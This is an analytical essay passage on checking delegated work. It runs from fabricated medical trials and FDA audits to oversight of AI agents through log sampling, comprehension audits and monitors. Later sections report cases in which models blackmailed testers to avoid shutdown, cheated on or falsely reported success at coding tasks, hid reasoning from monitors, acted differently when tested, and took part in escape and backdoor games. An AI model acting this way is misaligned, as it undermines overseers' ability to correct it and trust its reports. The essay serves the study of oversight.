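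Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, then examined all 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. He had the spreadsheet with each patient's data for 153 of them. Among these 153 trials, he found false data in 44 percent and called 26 percent "zombies", meaning he thought their problems were bad enough that a journal would have had to retract them. Among the 373 trials without a spreadsheet, he found false data in 2 percent and called 1 percent zombies.

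The difference isn't entirely due to the spreadsheets, because Carlisle did not request them at random. At first he asked only when something looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal routinely asked for them from the countries that submitted the most papers. Comparing all trials submitted before and after this change avoids some of the selection bias. Carlisle found false data in 4 percent of trials before the change and 29 percent after it. Fabrication seems unlikely to have increased sevenfold in a few months, so much of the increase probably reflects better detection.

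At those rates, an editor would have to examine about 120 trials under the old policy and 14 under the new one to be 99 percent sure of finding at least one bad trial. The deeper check is therefore more efficient unless it costs more than about eight times as much per trial.

A spreadsheet helps because it contains far more numbers for a forger to get wrong. A typical paper gave averages for about five patient characteristics, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle colored the cells by value, plotted the columns and looked for repeated sequences. One spreadsheet of 536 rows, from a trial the journal had already published, contained many copied blocks that became obvious only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight.

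He missed some false trials even with the data. He noticed the repeated numbers in one only when the authors sent a fourth revision, and they then explained that a medical student had made up the data. Three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed, which he saw only when he compared the three spreadsheets. His judgments of what was false are also his own opinion, as he admits, and his suspicion of certain countries may have affected them.

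Editors couldn't have picked out the worst trials in advance. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's study. All 35 that Carlisle had judged beyond repair were among those with patient data. They came from single hospitals or centers and had somewhat fewer authors, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. The standard appraisal for risk of bias was little help, since it rated 34 percent of the worst trials as high risk, compared with 44 percent of those with milder problems.

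In AI oversight, the spreadsheet corresponds to the full log of an agent's run, and the paper to the agent's report. An overseer with a day for checking would probably do better to go through one log thoroughly than to read eight reports.

### Inspections by the FDA

Journals mostly have to ask authors for data, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send inspectors. Its program for inspecting clinical research dates from the late 1970s, according to the National Academies. Inspectors spend several days going through a trial site's records. They check that the doctors followed the protocol, patients gave consent and an ethics board had approved the research. They may also compare the reported data with other records. Pink Sheet's *FDA CONDUCTED 316 INVESTIGATIONS OF CLINICAL RESEARCHERS IN 1989* gives an average of 200 to 250 routine data audits.

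*Policing Research Misconduct* (2015) describes the results of audits from 1977 to 1990 as consistent with a misconduct rate of about 2 percent. If that is right, 225 audits have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one person, but on average they catch only four or five. The program can therefore show that misconduct exists without directly removing much of it.

An inspection also does little for readers if they never hear about it. For *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), the journalism professor Charles Seife looked for inspections between 1998 and 2013 that had led to the agency's most severe rating. According to HealthDay's *Problems Spotted in Clinical Trials Can Go Unreported*, he and his students identified nearly 60 affected trials and 78 articles based on them. Only three of the articles mentioned the violations. Seife wrote in Slate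 (2015) that about 600 trials involved a researcher who had failed an inspection, but the FDA had blacked out so much of the paperwork that his team could identify the drug and the company for only about 100.

Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes a worse failure. Over about ten years, the FDA inspector Patrick Stone had made many routine visits to the Houston laboratory of Cetero Research, which tested drugs for companies around the world. He returned in 2010 because a former employee alleged that the firm had tampered with records and manipulated data. The next year the FDA announced that years of the firm's studies were potentially worthless, but it did not withdraw or name any of the drugs involved.

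An insider's tip started the investigation, after a decade of routine visits. The formula's *d* may have been close to zero for this kind of fraud, in which case no number of visits would have been enough. Once someone has found falsification, the FDA (1991) advises companies to examine everything else the employees involved have worked on, which is sensible given how Bik's duplicated images clustered.

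### Whether audits deter

An audit program that catches few people directly may still be worth having if everyone else becomes more careful. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated this with 100 imaginary laboratories. Each has a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer papers but also fewer false positives, meaning false hypotheses that the laboratory reports as true. The chance that a laboratory makes this mistake when it tests a false hypothesis is

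α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*),

where *W* is its chance of recognizing a true hypothesis, set at 0.8. At an effort of 75, α is 0.8/16, or 5 percent. At an effort of 1, it is 67 percent.

In each round one old laboratory closes, and a productive one founds a "child" that copies its level of effort, with occasional small changes. Laboratories that put in less effort publish more and so have more children. Without audits, nearly every simulation ended with all the laboratories at minimum effort. In the main version of the audits, inspectors examine a laboratory's whole record and close it if its error rate is in the worst third. An audited laboratory that survives raises its effort by 5 points, and so do its parent and children.

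| Assumptions | Simulations that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| No audits | 0.2% |
| Inspectors audit 1.94% of papers | 95.0% |
| Inspectors audit 1.35% of papers | 71.4% |
| 1.35%, but they never close a laboratory | 90.0% |
| 1.35%, but only the audited laboratories raise their effort | 5.3% |
| 1.35%, but only their parents and children raise it | 42.6% |
| 1.35%, but nobody raises their effort | 0.4% |
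| 1.35%, but all start at an effort of 50 | 0.0% |

Nearly all the benefit of audits comes from laboratories working harder afterwards, and very little from closing bad ones. Barnett and colleagues write that the extra effort of the audited laboratories mattered more than that of related laboratories, but their own figures, in the fifth and sixth rows, suggest the opposite. If the figures are right, audits work mainly by getting people who only hear about them to work harder.

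The simulation assumes that audits make people more careful, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also assumes that inspectors know exactly which findings are false, although adding a 20 percent error to their counts did not make the audits less effective. The result is also fragile, because the audits failed every time when the simulation started at an effort of 50, where the false positive rate is 7 percent instead of 5. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real laboratories may already be past that point. They estimate that auditing 1.94 percent of papers would cost $169 per published paper, which would be cheap if it worked, and they recommend a small trial to find out.

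There is little evidence from real audits. The low rate of duplicated images at the *Journal of Cell Biology* could mean that its authors are more careful, that the staff catch the duplications, or that careless authors submit elsewhere. Medical Brief gives some support for the last explanation. It reports that Carlisle rejected every trial he judged a zombie, but most of them had appeared in other journals within three years. According to Science-Based Medicine's *Reporting Research Misconduct*, 2 percent of FDA investigations in 2013 uncovered misconduct, about the same as in the early years. If inspections had greatly reduced misconduct, the rate would probably have fallen, but nobody knows what it would have been without them, and the agency may have changed how it chooses sites.

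Rare audits are likely to be a weak deterrent. Suppose that skipping a careful reading saves an engineer two hours, that auditors examine 2 percent of the work, and that they notice a quarter of the skipped readings in what they examine. Each time she skips a reading, she has a one in 200 chance of getting caught. If she considers only her own time, the penalty has to take more than 400 hours of it before reading the code is worthwhile. But most people care about more than their own time. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more carefully.

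### Comprehension audits

The AI oversight technique most like these inspections is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026. It tests what the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand about it, using something like a doctoral oral exam. No laboratory has tried it yet.

The auditors, preferably from outside the laboratory, first spend time learning how it works. They then follow its projects and select a contribution, a piece of work that a person or team is responsible for, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change in how the laboratory trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditors can choose one because it is important or because the records suggest that nobody read the code, but they should choose some at random. Otherwise, like Carlisle in 2017, they would find a high rate of failures among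 the suspicious cases without knowing what it implied about the rest.

Next, the auditors study the code, the results and the record of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to help them learn, but they must understand the work well enough to ask the questions themselves. If the records already show that people were closely involved, the auditors can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why, unless they selected the contribution at random.

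The team then gets too little notice to study for a meeting, which might last 90 minutes. Members may use an AI tool to find a file and show it on the screen, but not to analyze it or to answer for them. They also have to say if an answer relies on something they learned after they approved the work. At least one member must be able to thoroughly answer each question about the design, the code or the process. They also need to know the results well. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since no one in the field can do that fully.

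An invented example in the paper shows how the questioning is supposed to work. Agents have written most of a program that runs many training experiments, scores them and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader describes the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore be ranked first partly because of scores for tests that were never run. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, so the team fails the audit. Colleagues had reviewed every change to the program, and its automatic tests were passing.

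The auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if someone could adequately answer questions about everything important. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gaps are in a less critical part or arose because an expert recently left. It fails if there is a significant gap in a central part.

After a failure, the laboratory must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team shows that it understands the work. An appeal does not lift the halt, and a team that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions. A unit that fails repeatedly loses the right to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized for a bad answer, which should make them more willing to admit that they don't know. A delayed release may be deterrent enough, because a team could easily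 lose more than the 400 hours in the example above.

Bodkin and colleagues base their case for such audits partly on their data on public code, where human comments per line had fallen by more than half since early 2024. Their monthly figures show that in the first quarter of 2024, developers merged about 12,000 changes that no human but the author had reviewed, 24 percent of the total. In the second quarter of 2026 there were about 45,500, or 31 percent. The 42 accounts that submit the most changes made well over a third of these. The counts grew partly because the number of active projects in the data more than doubled, but that doesn't explain why the unreviewed share rose.

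Even a reviewed change may have received little attention. Outside those 42 accounts, only 20 to 26 percent of merged changes had any human comment on a particular line. A reviewer may read carefully without commenting, but as the invented example suggests, a record of reviews can't show whether anyone understood the code. This is the best argument for asking people directly.

The time each audit takes limits how low a failure rate the audits can detect. A proposed pilot of 22 audits would have a 90 percent chance of revealing a failure rate of 10 percent, and would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from laboratory staff. At about 45 auditor hours each, the 17 audits that would almost certainly reveal a 25 percent failure rate would take about 770 hours, and the 90 for a 5 percent rate about 4,100. The 4,603 audits for a 0.1 percent rate would take one person more than a hundred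 years.

A laboratory could run 17 audits a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues give as an example of a modest budget. That is probably enough to detect a general loss of understanding, their main concern. But by the rule of three, 17 passes in a row would only put the failure rate below about 18 percent, assuming the auditors recognize every gap. The pilot would not test whether they do, because a lack of failures could mean either that the teams understand their work or that the questions are too easy. A laboratory could test the auditors by occasionally sending them people who had only skimmed the work, much as the *BMJ* planted errors to test its referees.

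Understanding is also different from being right. In a second invented example, an engineer excludes an odd test result for a poor reason, admits under questioning that he can't justify it, and passes because he understands what he did. Bodkin and colleagues intend this outcome, so that a failing grade always means the same thing. A laboratory would therefore need other checks for mistakes, and the comprehension audit would show whether its staff can still carry out those checks.

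### Single events and failures timed to avoid inspection

All of these methods work best against faults that recur. If a thousand agents misread an instruction in the same way, the overseer will probably see it in the first few logs she opens. But random checks are likely to miss a single catastrophic act. If one of 100,000 runs contains sabotage, 90 random checks have less than one chance in a thousand of including it, and she would have to open 99,000 logs to have a 99 percent chance. The formula gives the same number of checks for a pile of any size only if the failure rate is fixed, and here the rate shrinks as the pile grows.

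She can improve her chances by having software read everything and pass the suspicious cases to people, as Barnett and colleagues also suggest for laboratories. Random checks then matter less, but they are still useful for estimating how much the software misses. If she opens 300 unflagged logs and finds nothing, she can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of them are bad, though in a pile of 100,000 that could still be nearly 1,000 logs.

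Sampling also fails if the producer can tell when a check is coming. A research site that expects inspectors can tidy its records, and authors who know that a journal will ask for spreadsheets can learn to fabricate more convincing ones. The best defense is to choose the sample after the work is finished, from records made at the time, so that the producer can't know during the work which parts will be examined. This is easier for an AI laboratory than it was for the FDA, because computers can log every run as it happens.

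Random sampling doesn't help with anything that never enters the log. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a secret project could escape their audits, though they think a large one would be detectable from the computing power it used. An agent that can edit its own log, or act where nobody keeps records, can keep those actions out of the records being sampled, and a random sample of what remains will show no sign of them.

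## Where AI output differs from scholarly output

Referees and government inspectors checked people who worked slowly and had reputations to lose. AI agents work fast and have no careers, though they can leave far better records than any scholar did. Whether the older methods will work for AI depends partly on these differences and partly on whether checking work is easier than doing it. If it isn't, an overseer saves little by delegating.

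### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is usually easier than doing it. He wanted AI systems to do most of the research on alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend) while people focused on judging the results. Leike pointed out that football fans who could never play professionally can see which team is ahead, and that shoppers who couldn't build a phone can compare two of them. A company spends much less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest.

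Leike also cited the NeurIPS experiment as evidence that judging research is easier than doing it. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77 percent of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of that agreement would occur by chance. Leike's other argument is stronger. If judging alignment research were no easier than doing it, human researchers would be stuck too, because anyone who found a solution could not convince the others that it worked.

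Institutions also rely on work that no single member can check. Mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups for decades, though hardly anyone could have checked all of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith thinks humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating normal science, and that much alignment research is normal science. He is less hopeful about work that depends on argument alone, such as philosophy and futurism.

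Leike listed exceptions himself. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without a laboratory. Work designed to deceive is also harder to judge than honest work. If a reviewer can't safely run code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects to the general principle that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People often support this principle with mathematical puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Wentworth points out that these puzzles belong to a class called NP, which mathematicians define roughly as problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*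 gives the more practical example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. However, a visitor can quickly check only the features they can see, not whether the site stores passwords safely.

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing the claim that checking a paper is easier than producing it with the claim that reviewers have enough time to check it. Suppose a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 300 to check properly, including a repeat of the main experiment. Checking is easier than writing, but a referee with three hours still can't do it. If AI agents can produce the paper overnight, the 300 hours of checking become most of the job. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for coding agents, verification has already become the harder problem. People seldom specify everything they want, so any automatic check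 is an imperfect measure of what they want, and training agents to pass the check makes it a worse one.

Checking is easiest where people can measure the result. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train ten common failures, such as deception, out of models. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Because the results could be scored, nobody had to decide whether the agents had good research judgment. But the scores cover only behavior in tests, and someone still has to judge how well they predict behavior elsewhere.

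### Clients who can't tell good work from bad

Wentworth's main worry is the overseer's ignorance. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. A less scrupulous expert could have drawn something that looked right and hidden the problems.

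He thinks something like this happens by default when people delegate thinking they couldn't do themselves. They can't choose a good expert, since recognizing one takes some expertise. Similarly, developers who can't recognize good research can't train a model to produce it. People who delegate may also fail to notice that anything has gone wrong, and then they can't improve by trial and error.

A reply to the post objects that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so even an ignorant client gets some benefit from an expert who explains things well. The study by Recchia and colleagues partly supports both sides, because people who questioned a model about unfamiliar subjects got most of the benefit of its knowledge but did not become good at catching its mistakes.

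Wentworth proposes that overseers learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. The reasoning behind comprehension audits is similar.

### Corrections that took years

Science has coped with bad judgment largely by correcting it later. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves traveled through. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment counted heavily against it, but physicists abandoned it only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Their reluctance was understandable, since every other wave they knew of needed something to travel through.

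Physics has precise experiments, but self-correction is less reliable in fields where hypotheses are harder to test. Psychology, for example, was more than a century old when the 2015 replication project failed to reproduce most of the results it tested.

AI laboratories build on their results much sooner than journals retract flawed studies. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) dates Anthropic model releases to May, September and November 2025, about one every three months. In the VITALITY project, half of the retractions of medical trials took more than 21 months. At that pace, an error in Anthropic's research could affect about seven releases before anyone corrected it.

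Each of those models might also help build the next. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes in the overall assessment of whether a new model is safe, because a laboratory could release a dangerous model before anyone noticed them.

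Developers can also correct a model's behavior quickly when somebody notices the problem. According to Leike, who now works at Anthropic, most of the leading models of early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training material aimed at this kind of behavior, and its new models from September onward almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. No scientific field has changed its practitioners' habits in a few months. But the blackmail was easy for a reader to recognize, unlike a subtle error in a safety assessment.

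### Copies without careers

Scientific correction also depends on people who make different mistakes, and AI models tend to make similar ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that this similarity can mislead an overseer even when every individual result is sound. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dishonest model 10 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. If half of each test's misses come from one assumption that all three share, the chance is about one in 20. Judging the combined risk therefore requires an estimate of how much the tests have in common, and there is no reliable way to make one.

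AI agents have no reputation to protect. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. These are extreme cases, since the only honest response was to admit failure. A scholar's career can also encourage dishonesty as well as honesty, since paper mills found customers among researchers who needed publications.

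For an AI model, training does some of what a career does for a person, because developers reward work that reviewers approve of. This removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. For example, suppose that a model's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. If training removes errors in the same proportions, the results are:

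| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 | 26% |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 | 65% |

The work has improved, since 17 errors get past the reviewers instead of 26. But reviewers who remember catching three-quarters of the errors now catch about a third, and they can't tell. Referees of human papers have a milder version of this problem, because authors also learn what referees object to.

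Some of the remaining errors may be ones no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human mistakes might not think to check the file name.

### Complete logs and the people who read them

An AI laboratory can record every command an agent runs. FDA inspectors, by contrast, had to work from whatever records a research site had kept, and nobody can now find out which passages the Magdeburg assistants read but left out.

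However, few people seem to read agents' logs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in summer 2025, 12 of whom used software agents every day. The developers put a lot of effort into oversight before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, blocking certain actions, agreeing on a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning.

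They spent more effort on reviewing the finished work, but relied on four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's own summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

A developer who takes the last shortcut is in the position of Wentworth's ignorant client. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same request and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This is Maskelyne's method, but without any assurance that the two agents worked independently.

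Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair because a developer who asks for a correction may have to review all the code again. The study relied on participants' accounts of their own work, so it can't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for one company, and most participants gave their agents small tasks, where watching the agent matters less. The temptation to skim is probably greater now that tasks are longer and agents are better.

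Models can read the logs instead, and Leike says Claude already does most of this work for his team. This helps only if the logs contain evidence of what went wrong.

### Reasoning that leaves no record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have other models check it for signs of trouble. Editors had no equivalent, because a referee sees only the finished argument and not the author's private doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

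AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and warned in May 2026 that monitorability could decline. By December, AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

One such property is that models need to write things down to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and at evading monitors that saw only their actions. The tests measured what models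 can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

The trend may be hard to reverse, because it comes partly from improving the models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training on text could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Later training by trial and error could give them more control over what they wrote. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. An overseer would then have to rely more on actions and results, as auditors of human work always have.

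Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. AISI found that some changed their behavior depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. People do this too, but an inspector can arrive unannounced, while a model may recognize a test from small oddities in the task. Leike reports that Anthropic found a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. Removing it produced a model that was less aware of tests and better behaved. He concludes that test awareness plays only a minor part in Anthropic's improved results. That is reassuring about one model, though the conclusion still relied on tests and on signals from inside the model.

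### Reruns and planted errors

Removing the training data was also an experiment that no historian could run. An AI laboratory can retrain a model without certain data, or restart an agent from the same point with one instruction changed, but nobody can repeat the *Magdeburg Centuries* with Catholic assistants to see how much the plan affected their choice of extracts.

AI work is also easier to repeat. Replication projects in the social sciences needed hundreds of researchers, whereas Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times. This would expose results that were due to luck, but not a bug in the program that measures the results, since every repeat would use the same program. An overseer learns more from ten repeats with separately written measuring programs than from 100 that share one.

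The greatest advantage may be that planted-error tests are easier to run on AI output. The *BMJ* had to recruit hundreds of referees, while a laboratory can insert errors into thousands of pieces of AI work and have a model review them all on the same day. With 1,000 planted errors, it can measure a catch rate of 70 percent to within about three percentage points. Bodkin and colleagues describe a further step, proposed in 2026, in which a laboratory would direct an AI system to sabotage its research and see whether the usual oversight caught the sabotage.

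These tests are reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. AISI built an automatic monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and estimated the monitor's miss rate from cases people identified by hand. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums, which is sensible because the cases people can find are probably the easier ones. In the example above, a laboratory that planted only obvious errors would measure a catch rate of 90 percent, though reviewers catch only a third of the errors that remain after training.

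### Wider gaps in ability

Oversight gets harder when the system under review is much more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between AI models, in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They used Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

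*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9 percent of games. A model can be better at one role than the other, so Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent and compared both ratings with its general ability.

They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every link has to hold. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, they estimated these chances:

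| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so debate's much higher figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

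The formula also shows why it matters whether judging is easier than producing. If the two roles are equally hard, dividing a 400-point gap into two steps lowers the overseer's chance of success, because the overseer has a 24 percent chance at each step and only a 6 percent chance of passing both. If the overseer's role is easier by 300 points, a single step succeeds 36 percent of the time. With two steps, the chance is 64 percent at each and 41 percent for both. With four steps, the chance at each rises to 76 percent, but the chance of passing all four falls to 33 percent. A chain of overseers therefore helps only where judging is easier than producing, and even then too many steps reduce the overall chance of success.

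These percentages predict real oversight poorly. The models are old, and people often found the hidden flaws in the programs obvious. Stronger models were better at producing flaws that worked, but not at concealing them. In Wargames, the AI only played at escaping, and another model decided whether it had succeeded. A real escape would be very different. A real overseer may also get many chances to catch a fault. If it recurs in 20 independent tasks and she has a 10 percent chance of catching it each time, she has an 88 percent chance of catching it at least once.

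### The methods that survived

Even if AI agents behaved exactly like scholars, the historical record would still be biased toward methods that lasted. Wentworth's objection to mathematical puzzles also applies to these methods. Scholars could delegate indexing because mistakes in an index were easy to notice, so its success is little evidence about work whose mistakes are hard to notice. Failures also leave fewer traces; for example, a navigator who lost his ship because of a wrong figure in a table could not write to Maskelyne about it.

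For most of these methods, "success" meant that scholarship continued. Bowkis and colleagues observe that science has generally progressed despite many bad judgments. It did so even though referees missed most of the errors in planted-error tests. Suppose a method is equally likely to have caught 90 percent of errors or 30 percent. If scholarship had a 99 percent chance of continuing in the first case and a 95 percent chance in the second, learning that it continued raises the probability of the first case only from 50 to 51 percent.

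A method's disappearance is also weak evidence that it worked badly. *Chemical Abstracts* stopped using volunteers because it had computers and more money. Nobody had shown that the volunteers' abstracts were inaccurate. Some of the best-documented cases, such as the ivermectin trials and Greenberg's citation network, attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they may make science look worse than it is.

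Random samples and planted-error tests avoid much of this bias, because researchers choose the material before they know the result. Most date from the past 30 years and come from medicine, psychology and computer science. Nobody has a comparable error rate for the scholars' households, the indexes or the Magdeburg team.
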